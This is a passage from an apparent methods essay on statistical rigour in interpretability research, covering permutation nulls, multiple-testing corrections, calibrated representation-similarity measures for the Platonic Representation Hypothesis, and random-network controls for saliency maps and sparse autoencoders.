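The null maxima are probably also too low, because each prompt supplied 100 answers and the shuffle moved each answer separately. This is the same error as shuffling labels token by token within an answer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen resample whole prompts for some of their other results, and keeping each prompt's answers together would have helped here too. A difference of 31.55 might well remain significant under that shuffle, but the reported p-value doesn't show that.

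The largest difference belongs to latent 32345, which comes 15th in the ranking that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used to select latents. The paper mainly studies the top-ranked latent, labelled "philosophy-of-mind". Its difference is 11.87, which is also far above the threshold of 3.34.

For the ranking, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen z-scored each difference by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the differences over the whole dictionary. They report that the resulting statistic is larger under random labels than under real ones. The standard deviation is large under real labels because they separate many latents, but it shrinks under random labels because only small, noisy differences remain. Dividing by it therefore removes the overall size of the differences, which was the evidence. For example, if the top difference is 30 and the standard deviation is 1 under real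 labels, z = 30, but if they are 1.5 and 0.03 under random labels, z = 50.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore ran the permutation test on raw differences. This is reasonable, but it favours latents with large activations and does not show that the ranking score itself beats a null. Dividing each latent's difference by the standard deviation of its own shuffled differences would have put the latents on a common scale without this problem.

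### Sixty tests and no winner

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false positives but miss more real effects, which matters when the main result is that nothing passed. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, report such a result for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, many layers contain several dozen small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers shrink these models by removing experts that look unimportant in statistics averaged over a body of text.

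Engmann and colleagues tested four of these statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the average weight it then gives the expert, the size of the expert's activations and how much those activations vary. At each of 200 token positions, they removed the active expert with the highest value and measured how much next-token prediction worsened, then did the same for the active expert with the lowest value. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the one with the highest value should worsen the prediction more.

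Four statistics at five layers in three models gave 60 tests. A result counted only if a t-test gave p < .0025, which is .05 divided by the 20 tests per model, and a Wilcoxon test confirmed it. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the differences, so a few extreme tokens affect it less. None of the 60 results met this standard. The closest was the variability of activations at the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, with p = .002 on the t-test but .036 on the Wilcoxon test.

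Such a null result is informative only if the test could have detected a real effect. To check this, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them for the specific token under test. At the last layer of OLMoE, another of the models, this produced an effect of 0.231 standard deviations, with p = .0013 on the t-test. This met the corrected threshold, which was .01 because the check involved only five tests per model, and they conclude that their method had enough power. But the Wilcoxon p-value was .019. They had rejected the Qwen result, whose Wilcoxon p-value was .036, so their rule evidently requires the Wilcoxon test to pass the corrected threshold as well, and the check also fails by that rule.

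The power was modest. With 200 positions, an observed effect must be about 0.22 standard deviations to reach p < .0025, so a true effect of 0.2 would miss that threshold more often than not. Testing each layer separately can also miss a small effect that recurs across layers. For the size of an expert's activations, 14 of the 15 differences were in the predicted direction, which a fair coin would match about once in 2,000 tries, though the average effect was only about 0.06 standard deviations. This pattern justifies only a new test, because it is the best of four, picked after the fact, and the 15 tests may not be independent. Still, it is hard to reconcile with Engmann and colleagues' claim that the signs look like pure noise. Their more careful claim, that no statistic had a *reliably* positive effect, is consistent with the data.

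### Choices nobody wrote down

A search also includes the prompts a researcher tried and the layers they discarded. If the researcher recorded these options, each shuffle can search them too. For example, *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four attention heads in Gemma 4 31B, selected by an ablation experiment, were all among the top 38 of 192 heads on a text-copying score. Four heads drawn at random would all rank that high with probability .0013. The paper had specified the cut-off of 38 in advance, but it also let each shuffle choose the best of three cut-offs and three scores, which raised the p-value tenfold, to .0133.

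If the researcher can't rerun the discarded options but remembers roughly how many options were tried, multiplying p by that number gives an upper limit on the corrected p-value. Six prompts, eight layers and two ways of averaging over tokens make 96 combinations, which turns p = .001 into .096. Dividing .05 by p gives the maximum number of attempts at which a result is still significant at the .05 level, which is 50 for p = .001.

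A count of the candidates cannot include the choices that a researcher would have made differently if the data had looked different, and such choices can change the conclusion. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, a bias towards a number mentioned earlier, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found similar instability in circuit discovery, which tries to identify the model components responsible for a behaviour. Pairs of defensible analyses attributed the behaviour mainly to different bands of layers in 27 per cent of comparisons, even when the circuits were the same size, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits.

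Held-out confirmation removes the need to count candidates. The researcher searches one part of the data however they like, then tests only the winner on the rest. This second test has a single candidate, so the ordinary permutation null is correct. The test also gives a fairer estimate of the effect. The null of the maximum can show that a winner is better than chance, but the winning score remains inflated because the search favoured candidates that were lucky as well as good. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searched 1,089 locations in a language model for representations of demographic identity. To avoid this inflation, it selected locations on three prompt templates, scored them on a fourth, and used the held-out scores as its headline figures.

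*Preregistration* means publicly committing to the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, combined it with held-out confirmation in a study of sign errors, where a model doing mathematics writes a plus instead of a minus or vice versa. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, a direction and the criteria for success. After freezing the criteria in a version-controlled repository, they scored 2,253 new cases. Of 29 checks, 23 passed, and the paper reports the six failures. Subtracting the direction flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs when Llama-3.3-70B integrated by parts, but the same intervention on Phi-4 flipped almost none. The Llama sample is small, but the search can't have inflated the result.

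Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more useful, not pointless, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because an unreported search is then easier to run. A more serious problem is that a researcher can explore first and register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but this depends on their honesty. New data protect better because nobody can have tuned an analysis to cases that did not yet exist.

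A registered rule can also be a bad one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen fixed a rule for detecting latents that switch a model from one coherent style to another as the intervention gets stronger, then applied it to their top 50. It flagged one latent, whose output was repeated words separated by commas, and missed the switch they had already described. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) had a similar problem with attention heads. The best of 784 heads in Qwen-7B had an AUROC of 0.840, above the 0.821 required by the null of the maximum. But the registered rule also required each head to exceed a threshold based on its own shuffles, and this head failed because its threshold was 0.924. A threshold for one head should normally be lower than one for the best of 784, yet it was higher for 150 heads, and the paper ruled out the obvious explanation that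 these heads were nearly inactive. It reported the registered failure as its primary result, alongside the pass under the null of the maximum.

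## A case worked through: do the representations of different models converge?

A vision model trained only on pictures and a language model trained only on text may arrange matching inputs in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalized this observation into the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It holds that as neural networks grow and improve, their representations become more alike, even across different kinds of data, because they all approach the same statistical model of the world.

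Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the accompanying texts to language models. Their main evidence was that the similarity between the two sets of activations rose with the language model's performance. The hypothesis therefore requires this similarity to increase with scale, so the most serious rival explanation is that the similarity measure increases with scale even when the representations don't converge.

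### One global and one local measure

Similarity measures compare relations among inputs rather than individual numbers, because the 17th number in one network's activation has no particular connection with the 17th in another's. Let row i of a matrix X be the vision model's activation for picture i, and row i of Y the language model's activation for the matching text.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the four measures that Holmström and colleagues tested, is *global*, because it draws on the relations among all the inputs. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version is

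CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 1 if Y is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of X, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

*Mutual nearest neighbours* (mKNN) is *local*. For each input, it takes the k inputs with the closest activations in each network and computes the share that the two lists have in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

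Here n is the number of inputs and N_X(i) is the list of neighbours of input i in X. The two measures can disagree completely, even on four points. Suppose that three networks have activations of only two numbers:

| Network | apple | pear | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 9) | (10, 0) | (10, 9) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 9) | (10, 9) | (10, 0) |
| C | (0, 0) | (0, 10) | (9, 0) | (9, 10) |

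In both A and B, the nearest neighbour of "apple" is "pear" and the nearest neighbour of "car" is "bus", so with k = 1 their mKNN is 1. But B swaps "car" and "bus", which changes the distances between the fruits and the vehicles, and the CKA of A and B is only 100²/(100² + 81²) = 0.60. No distance changes by more than 1 between A and C, and their CKA is (90² + 90²)/(100² + 81²) = 0.98. But every word has a different nearest neighbour in C ("apple" is now closest to "car"), so their mKNN is 0.

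### Why unrelated networks score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's width (how many numbers each activation holds) and depth (how many layers it has) can each raise similarity scores when there is no real similarity.

The effect of width on CKA follows from its formula. Suppose that X and Y consist of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and that both networks have width d. The matrix XᵀY/(n − 1) then contains d² sample covariances whose true values are all zero. In a finite sample each one misses zero by some amount, and the square of that amount averages 1/(n − 1). CKA adds up squares, so positive and negative errors can't cancel, and the numerator averages d²/(n − 1). The denominator is roughly d + d²/(n − 1), because it also contains each network's own d variances of about 1. Dividing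 one by the other gives the chance level stated on the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*:

CKA of unrelated activations ≈ d / (d + n − 1)

With 1,024 inputs, unrelated activations would score about 0.50 at width 1,024 and about 0.80 at width 4,096. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their chance level is usually lower, but it still rises with width. Width also exaggerates real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two networks share a signal with a true CKA of, say, 0.25, the measured value approaches 1 as the networks get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed.

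Width has no such effect on mKNN, because two unrelated lists of k neighbours drawn from n − 1 candidates share an average of k/(n − 1) of their entries. For ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 1 per cent.

Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks therefore have more chances of a high score by luck. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs of layers, while a 40-layer and a 24-layer network give 960. Gröger and colleagues prove only an upper limit on this inflation, and the limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. In their simulations, though, the highest CKA between unrelated networks was systematically greater with 128 layers than with two. Those simulations drew every layer independently, which probably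 exaggerates the effect, since neighbouring layers in a real network resemble each other.

Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw CKA could have produced the reported trend without any convergence.

### Calibrating the scores

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling which text belongs to which picture, which leaves each network's width and internal geometry untouched. They use between 200 and 500 shuffles and place the real score among the shuffled ones. The threshold τ is the value at the 95 per cent mark of this combined list, so with 499 shuffles it is the 475th smallest of 500 scores. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

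s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score at or below τ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Suppose that a pair of small models has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a τ of 0.50, while a pair of large models has a raw CKA of 0.84 and a τ of 0.80. Both calibrated scores are 0.20, so the 0.24 rise in raw CKA disappears after calibration.

When the reported number is the highest over all pairs of layers, Gröger and colleagues take the threshold from the null distribution of that maximum. In their simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then picking the best did not remove the inflation.

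They prove that if the picture–text pairs are exchangeable and the networks are unrelated, the calibrated score has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding zero. This holds for any number of inputs, width, similarity measure and way of summarising the layers. However, testing the Platonic hypothesis involves comparing positive scores at different scales, and the proof doesn't establish that a score of 0.20 means the same amount of agreement for small and large models. That depends on the rescaling formula, for which the evidence is empirical. In simulations with a planted signal, calibrated CKA closely matched a version of CKA with a mathematically derived bias correction.

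### What the calibration changed

Gröger and colleagues then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on 1,024 picture–text pairs from Wikipedia. They compared 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision models from five families, for a total of 204 model pairs. For each similarity measure, they correlated the score with the language model's rank in capability.

| Measure | Type | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
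|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | Global | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | Local | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | Local | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of activations can be rotated onto another. Gröger and colleagues computed it for only one family of vision models, DINOv2, because each shuffle takes a lot of computation.

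The contrast between global and local measures is clear, and it recurred with videos in place of pictures, although the local trend then appeared only with the larger video models. But the correlations measure how consistently a score rises, not how steeply, so they don't show how much convergence is left. The correlation for linear CKA also remains above zero, at 0.45. That figure is considerably uncertain, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models from three families and the permutation test applies to each pair of models, not to the trend across pairs.

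Average inflation from width can't explain the whole trend. Unbiased CKA averages zero for unrelated activations of any width, yet its raw scores still had a correlation of 0.65 with capability. That correlation may come from the search over layers, or from a small real increase that the calibration removed along with the noise.

All 204 pairs were significant at the 5 per cent level on both global and local measures, and most had p ≈ .002, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. Calibration changed the sizes of the global scores, and therefore their trend, but a researcher who looked only at p-values would have concluded that it did not affect the hypothesis.

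Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on local distances. They used a version of CKA that replaces the products of activations with a similarity of exp(−r²/2σ²) for two inputs at distance r. When σ is small, the measure depends on how close the nearest inputs are. At σ = 0.1, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores fell to about zero and most pairs of models showed no significant similarity. At larger values of σ, similarity was significant again but showed no sustained rise with scale. They conclude that the models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how near those neighbours are.

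This conclusion is less secure than the others. At σ = 0.1, two inputs half a unit apart have a similarity of exp(−12.5), or about four in a million. If most inputs are at least that far apart, each input is similar only to itself in every network. Raw scores would then be close to 1 and shuffling would hardly change them, even if the networks agreed on local distances. The failed test may show only that the measure had little power at that setting.

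### Which hypothesis is left

Rising raw CKA is not good evidence that the overall geometry of vision and language models becomes more alike as they grow, because in the models tested, most of the rise disappears when each score is compared with its own chance level. The calibrated scores do stay above zero, so some global similarity remains. The project page also explicitly leaves open that global convergence might happen in larger or differently constructed settings.

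The version of the hypothesis that survives is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes increasingly place the same inputs close to one another. Gröger and colleagues call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis* and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. They point out that a perfect match in global geometry would also preserve every neighbourhood, while shared neighbourhoods don't imply a global match. An imperfect match may not preserve neighbourhoods, even when it is close. Networks A and C above, for example, have a CKA of 0.98 but no nearest neighbours in common.

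Shuffling the pairs also can't show why the neighbourhoods agree, let alone support the idea that models approach a true model of reality. Two networks that only separated animals from buildings would share far more neighbours than chance. *Reality and Practice*, a philosophical reply to Huh and colleagues, accepts the observed convergence and the mathematics but rejects the Platonic reading. It argues that the similarity measures compare only relations, and that the common endpoint in Huh and colleagues' theory is a statistic of which things occur together in the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later work, it interprets the shared geometry as a snapshot of human practice, which changes over time. Calibrating CKA can't distinguish between these readings, because both predict the same scores.

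### Agreement up to a rotation

The most ambitious later claim concerns how activations affect a model's output. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates an intermediate activation into words using the average effect that changes to the activation have on the final layer. At a given layer, the lens assigns each word a vector, which is the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. In an image classifier, it assigns a vector to each class in the same way. They asked whether one model's vectors are approximately a rotated copy of another's. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the question is about global geometry.

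They first compared 23 language models from five families on 1,456 words. Using a version of CKA corrected for the inflation described above, they found an average similarity of 0.78 in late layers between models of different families. Several controls put this number in context:

| Rival explanation | Control | Late-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (the finding itself) | – | 0.78 |
| Chance | Shuffle the word labels | 0.002 |
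| The output layers alone already agree | Use the output layer's word vectors without the J-lens | 0.64 |
| Untrained layers would pass those vectors through | Reset all intermediate layers to random weights | 0.57 |
| The training texts share word statistics | Remove what co-occurrence counts and GloVe word vectors predict | 0.72 |

The shuffled labels are by far the easiest of these controls to beat. For a claim about intermediate layers, the relevant baseline is 0.57 or 0.64, so the trained layers add something, but much of the 0.78 similarity is present without them. Murphy and Brostow also removed the part of each model's geometry that its output layer could predict, and the remainder still had a similarity of 0.54.

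They sampled the words evenly across ten frequency bands. This ensures variety, but two models could still both arrange words by frequency. Removing the co-occurrence statistics probably removes part of that effect. Shuffling labels only among words of similar frequency would have tested for this effect directly, but they report no such shuffle.

Next, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between pairs of language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no word stem with them. Testing on new words is essential because a rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters and can partly fit even shuffled word pairs. Rotations fitted on shuffled pairs reached a Procrustes similarity of 0.40, against 0.77 for the real pairs. They then pushed each receiving model with a rotated vector and recorded how the probabilities of some 2,500 other words changed. In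 late layers, these side effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiver's own vector. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78, so a rotation could transfer most of what any linear map could. A rotation fitted on shuffled pairs had a correlation of zero.

The critical vision test used 19 image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Murphy and Brostow paired each classifier with all 23 language models and fitted the rotations on 582 to 588 class names. On classes left out of the fit, a rotated word vector multiplied the odds of the intended class by about 20 on average, while rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect. All 437 pairs showed a positive effect in both directions. In a more striking demonstration, a rotated "elephant minus dog" vector made Qwen3-VL report an elephant in a photograph of a dog, but that model was trained on pictures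 and text together.

The agreement is partial, though. On the logarithmic scale Murphy and Brostow use, the rotated vectors had 23 per cent as much effect as the classifier's own vectors, and two-thirds of that effect was shared with closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. Broad categories explain only part of the agreement between vision and language, since shuffling names within a category produced more similarity than shuffling names freely (0.068 against 0.013), but much less than the real pairing.

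These results don't conflict with the calibrated scores of Gröger and colleagues, who also found some global similarity in every pair of models but did not find that it grew with scale. Murphy and Brostow offer little evidence of such growth between vision and language. With the best linear map, language models from 160 million to 32 billion parameters had nearly the same effect on the classifiers. Among language models, the similarity of J-lens vectors did rise with size, but mostly below one billion parameters.

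The J-lens result fails in some vision models. CLIP and SigLIP2 each combine an image network with a text network. The J-lens vectors of their image networks agreed about as well when those networks had random weights, so the agreement came from the text side. Murphy and Brostow also tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from pictures without labels, after training a linear classifier on top of each. The J-lens vectors of these networks shared neighbours with those of language models at a rate of 0.140, compared with 0.014 for shuffled names. But the rate was 0.174 when Murphy and Brostow gave the same networks random weights and fitted a new classifier.

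## Running the measure on untrained networks and random dictionaries

An untrained network can serve as a negative control model for any claim that training produced a structure. If the claim is true, the measure should be lower on the untrained network than on the trained one. The image networks with random weights were controls of this kind for the claim that training had produced their match with language models, and they matched better than the trained versions.

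A permutation null can't replace this control, because it keeps the network and shuffles only the labels. But its p-value formula still applies, with random networks in place of shuffles. The smallest possible p is 1/101 with the 100 random copies of BERT in the film-review experiment, but 1/2 with a single random network. A comparison with one random network is therefore convincing only if the gap between it and the trained network is far larger than the usual differences between random networks.

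### What each control preserves

Several controls remove the effects of training from a network, and they differ in what they preserve. The table starts with the one that preserves the least.

| Control | What it preserves | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | The architecture, the input text, a fixed vector for each token | Everything training changed, including the size of the weights |
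| Weights reshuffled within each matrix | The same, plus the exact set of values in each matrix | The arrangement of those values |
| Random weights with trained embeddings | The architecture, the text and the learned similarities between words | Whatever the layers after the embeddings learned |
| Random SAE directions on a trained network | The whole trained network | The directions the SAE learned |

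Training changes both the size and the arrangement of a network's weights, so a measure may drop on a freshly initialised network only because its activations are smaller. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix rules this out because it keeps every value, including outliers. *Embeddings* are the vectors a language model assigns to tokens before its first layer, and trained embeddings already place "dog" near "cat". Evidence for a claim about what the later layers compute should therefore beat a control that keeps the trained embeddings. In Murphy and Brostow's comparison of language models, for instance, most of the similarity remained when they reset only the intermediate layers.

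The best control removes what the claim is about and preserves as much else as possible. Analysts can also combine these schemes, for instance by reshuffling every matrix except the embeddings.

### Saliency maps and edge detectors

The check comes from work on image classifiers. A *saliency map* shades each pixel of an image by its apparent importance to the classifier's decision, and researchers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 network with random ones in 17 steps, from the output to the input, and redrew the maps at each step. This *cascading* scheme shows which layers a method depends on. They also randomised one layer at a time. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable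 AI* (2024) describes a third option, which is to shuffle a layer's trained weights.

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score would change with a small change to each pixel. Gradient maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights, as did maps from GradCAM, a method based on the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no classifier. Such a map looks like a good explanation because people usually expect the evidence for "bird" to be at the bird's edges.

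For some methods, the result depended on the test statistic. Integrated Gradients and a related method multiply the gradient by the input, so the input image is visible in the map whatever the gradient is. The outline of the bird remained visible after several randomization steps, and the maps stayed similar when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the values. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

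*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also includes a control that keeps training but shuffles the labels of the training images. A new network was trained until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, so it had learned a great deal, but nothing about the relation between images and their true labels. When applied to this network on pictures of handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

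Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified is sensitive to random weights, and suggests that randomisation makes a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map can therefore change even if it was never a faithful explanation. As Adebayo and colleagues note, an explanation that fails because it doesn't depend on the weights might still be informative about the architecture, but it can't help anyone debug the trained model.

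### Sparse autoencoders on random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each layer they examined, they trained an SAE on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers and 32 latents active at a time. They then repeated this on four altered versions of each model:

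- *Step 0* is the model as its developers initialised it, before any training.
- *Re-randomised including embeddings* has new weights throughout. Heap and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix they replaced, which preserves the size of the weights but not their outliers.
- *Re-randomised excluding embeddings* is the same, except that the input and output word vectors keep their trained values.
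- The *noise control* has all its trained weights but receives a fresh random vector for every token, so "dog" never looks the same twice.

The noise control is not an untrained network. It shows what the scores look like when the input has no consistent structure to find.

An *automated interpretability score* measures how well a written description predicts when a latent is active. One language model reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description, such as "words for legal documents". A model then uses that description to judge other passages. In *fuzzing*, the passages contain marked tokens, and the model judges whether the marks fall where the latent was active. In *detection*, it judges whether a passage contains any activating token. The score is the AUROC of these judgements. Heap and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions and judge the passages, and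 sampled 100 latents from each SAE.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose scores also clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

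The randomised models were also broadly closer to the trained model than to the noise control in the share of variance explained and in the similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The two re-randomised versions resembled the trained model more than step 0 did, especially in the total activation of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the weights is responsible, which is a good reason not to rely on step 0 alone. They also report how much next-token prediction worsens when reconstructions replace the real activations, but this standard measure isn't useful for this comparison because a random network predicts very badly either way.

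One measure did separate the models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed the share pₜ of its activation that fell on each distinct token t in its top examples, and from those shares the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

With base-2 logarithms, a latent active only on the token "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract concept, because the noise control had the highest entropy. But only the trained model had latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score. These latents responded to many different words, and a short description still predicted which ones.

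### What the random networks were doing

There are two ways to defend SAEs against these results. The first is that an SAE full of latents that are each active on a single token will score well, because such latents are about the easiest kind to describe. Heap and colleagues print examples that support this. At layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one latent was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, simulators for medical students or running shoes. In a re-randomised model, another responded to "Stark" in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". These latents respond to spelling regardless of meaning, but they count as much as a latent for economic development in an average over 100 latents.

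The score also misses differences in SAE quality. Heap and colleagues trained some tiny SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions and four latents active at a time. These SAEs had clearly worse reconstructions than the full-sized ones but similar interpretability scores. So the failure to separate trained from random networks is partly due to the scoring pipeline, and a score that gave less credit for single tokens might well have separated them.

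The other reply is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D, with strengths z that are mostly zero, plus some noise ε. If the next layer multiplies x by any matrix W, then

x = Dz + ε becomes Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W changes the dictionary but not the strengths z. An SAE that could recover z before the multiplication may therefore be able to recover it afterwards, even if W is random. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in a small simulation Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network left the sparse structure visible. On this view, the SAE's description of the random network is correct, because text consists of discrete words, most of them rare, and the network passes that structure on.

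A random network may also create sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues fed the two-layer network Gaussian noise, SAEs could reconstruct its output almost as sparsely as its output for structured data. They leave open which effect dominates in the Pythia models. This matters when interpreting a latent, which could reflect a word preserved from the text or only sparsity produced by the architecture's random layers.

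Neither reply justifies inferring learned features from a high average score. If a random network passes on the structure of the text, finding that structure in a trained network is no evidence of learning. The replies do rule out the stronger conclusion that SAEs find nothing in trained models, which Heap and colleagues explicitly don't draw. They also mention that the same control gave the opposite result on networks that read chess games, where Karvonen and colleagues found SAEs far better at extracting meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, doesn't correspond to any single move in the input, so a random network has no ready-made version of it to pass on.

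### Random directions on a trained network

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on untrained networks. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did roughly the opposite in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricting what the SAE could learn about a trained network. They also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known.

Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features, drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions. Korznikov and colleagues gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active latents, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. In the more realistic setting, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all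 of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

Uneven frequency explains part of this. When frequencies were uneven, the most common 9 per cent of features supplied about 59 per cent of all activity, so an SAE could miss most of the dictionary with little loss in reconstruction. But this can't explain the results in the other setting, where every feature was equally common and the three weaker designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the 3,200 features there, but BatchTopK, one of the weaker designs, recovered only three, so an SAE can reconstruct well with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong.

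For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared full SAEs with partly random ones. An SAE has two sets of weights. The *encoder* determines how active each latent is on a given input, and the *decoder* holds the direction that each latent contributes to the reconstruction:

z = f(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z + b′

They built three baselines:

- The *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Training still adjusts the whole encoder.
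- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and lets each one move only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point. Training again adjusts the whole encoder.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights. Training adjusts the thresholds at which latents become active, and the whole decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen version after tracking a normal SAE during training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, the SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, although most of its directions had barely changed.

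They tested interpretability much as Heap and colleagues did, but scored it as accuracy. For *sparse probing*, they picked the latent that best separated examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measured how well that latent alone could classify new examples. For *causal editing*, they tried to change one fact in the model's activations, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there. The editing score averages success at changing the target and success at leaving the rest alone. They report that their baselines match full SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing.

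Those figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure. The table shows each baseline's results separately for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
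| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the full SAE on every metric. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on causal editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it would fail completely on the target and succeed completely on the rest. Across all the models and layers tested, full SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three runs per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two scores are equal.

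The probing result is still damaging. Each SAE on Gemma had 73,728 latents, and the best of so many will predict almost any concept to some degree. Running the same search on a random dictionary of the same size controls for this, much as the null of the maximum does, and shows that a score of 0.69 requires no learned directions. The frozen decoder beat the guessing level of 0.5 by 0.192, which is 87 per cent of the full SAE's margin of 0.221.

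### What the frozen baselines still learn

Two of these three baselines train their encoders freely, and the encoder determines when a latent is active, which interpretability and probing scores depend on. It would therefore be wrong to describe the baselines as random SAEs. They show that a high score doesn't require learned directions, but it may still require some learning. Only the frozen encoder fixes the activity patterns in advance, apart from the thresholds, and it did worst on single-latent probing. About 30 per cent of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, which is more than we might expect from random patterns but still far from the full SAE, whose average score was 0.90.

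The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction v with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start r can have the form

v = 0.8r + 0.6u

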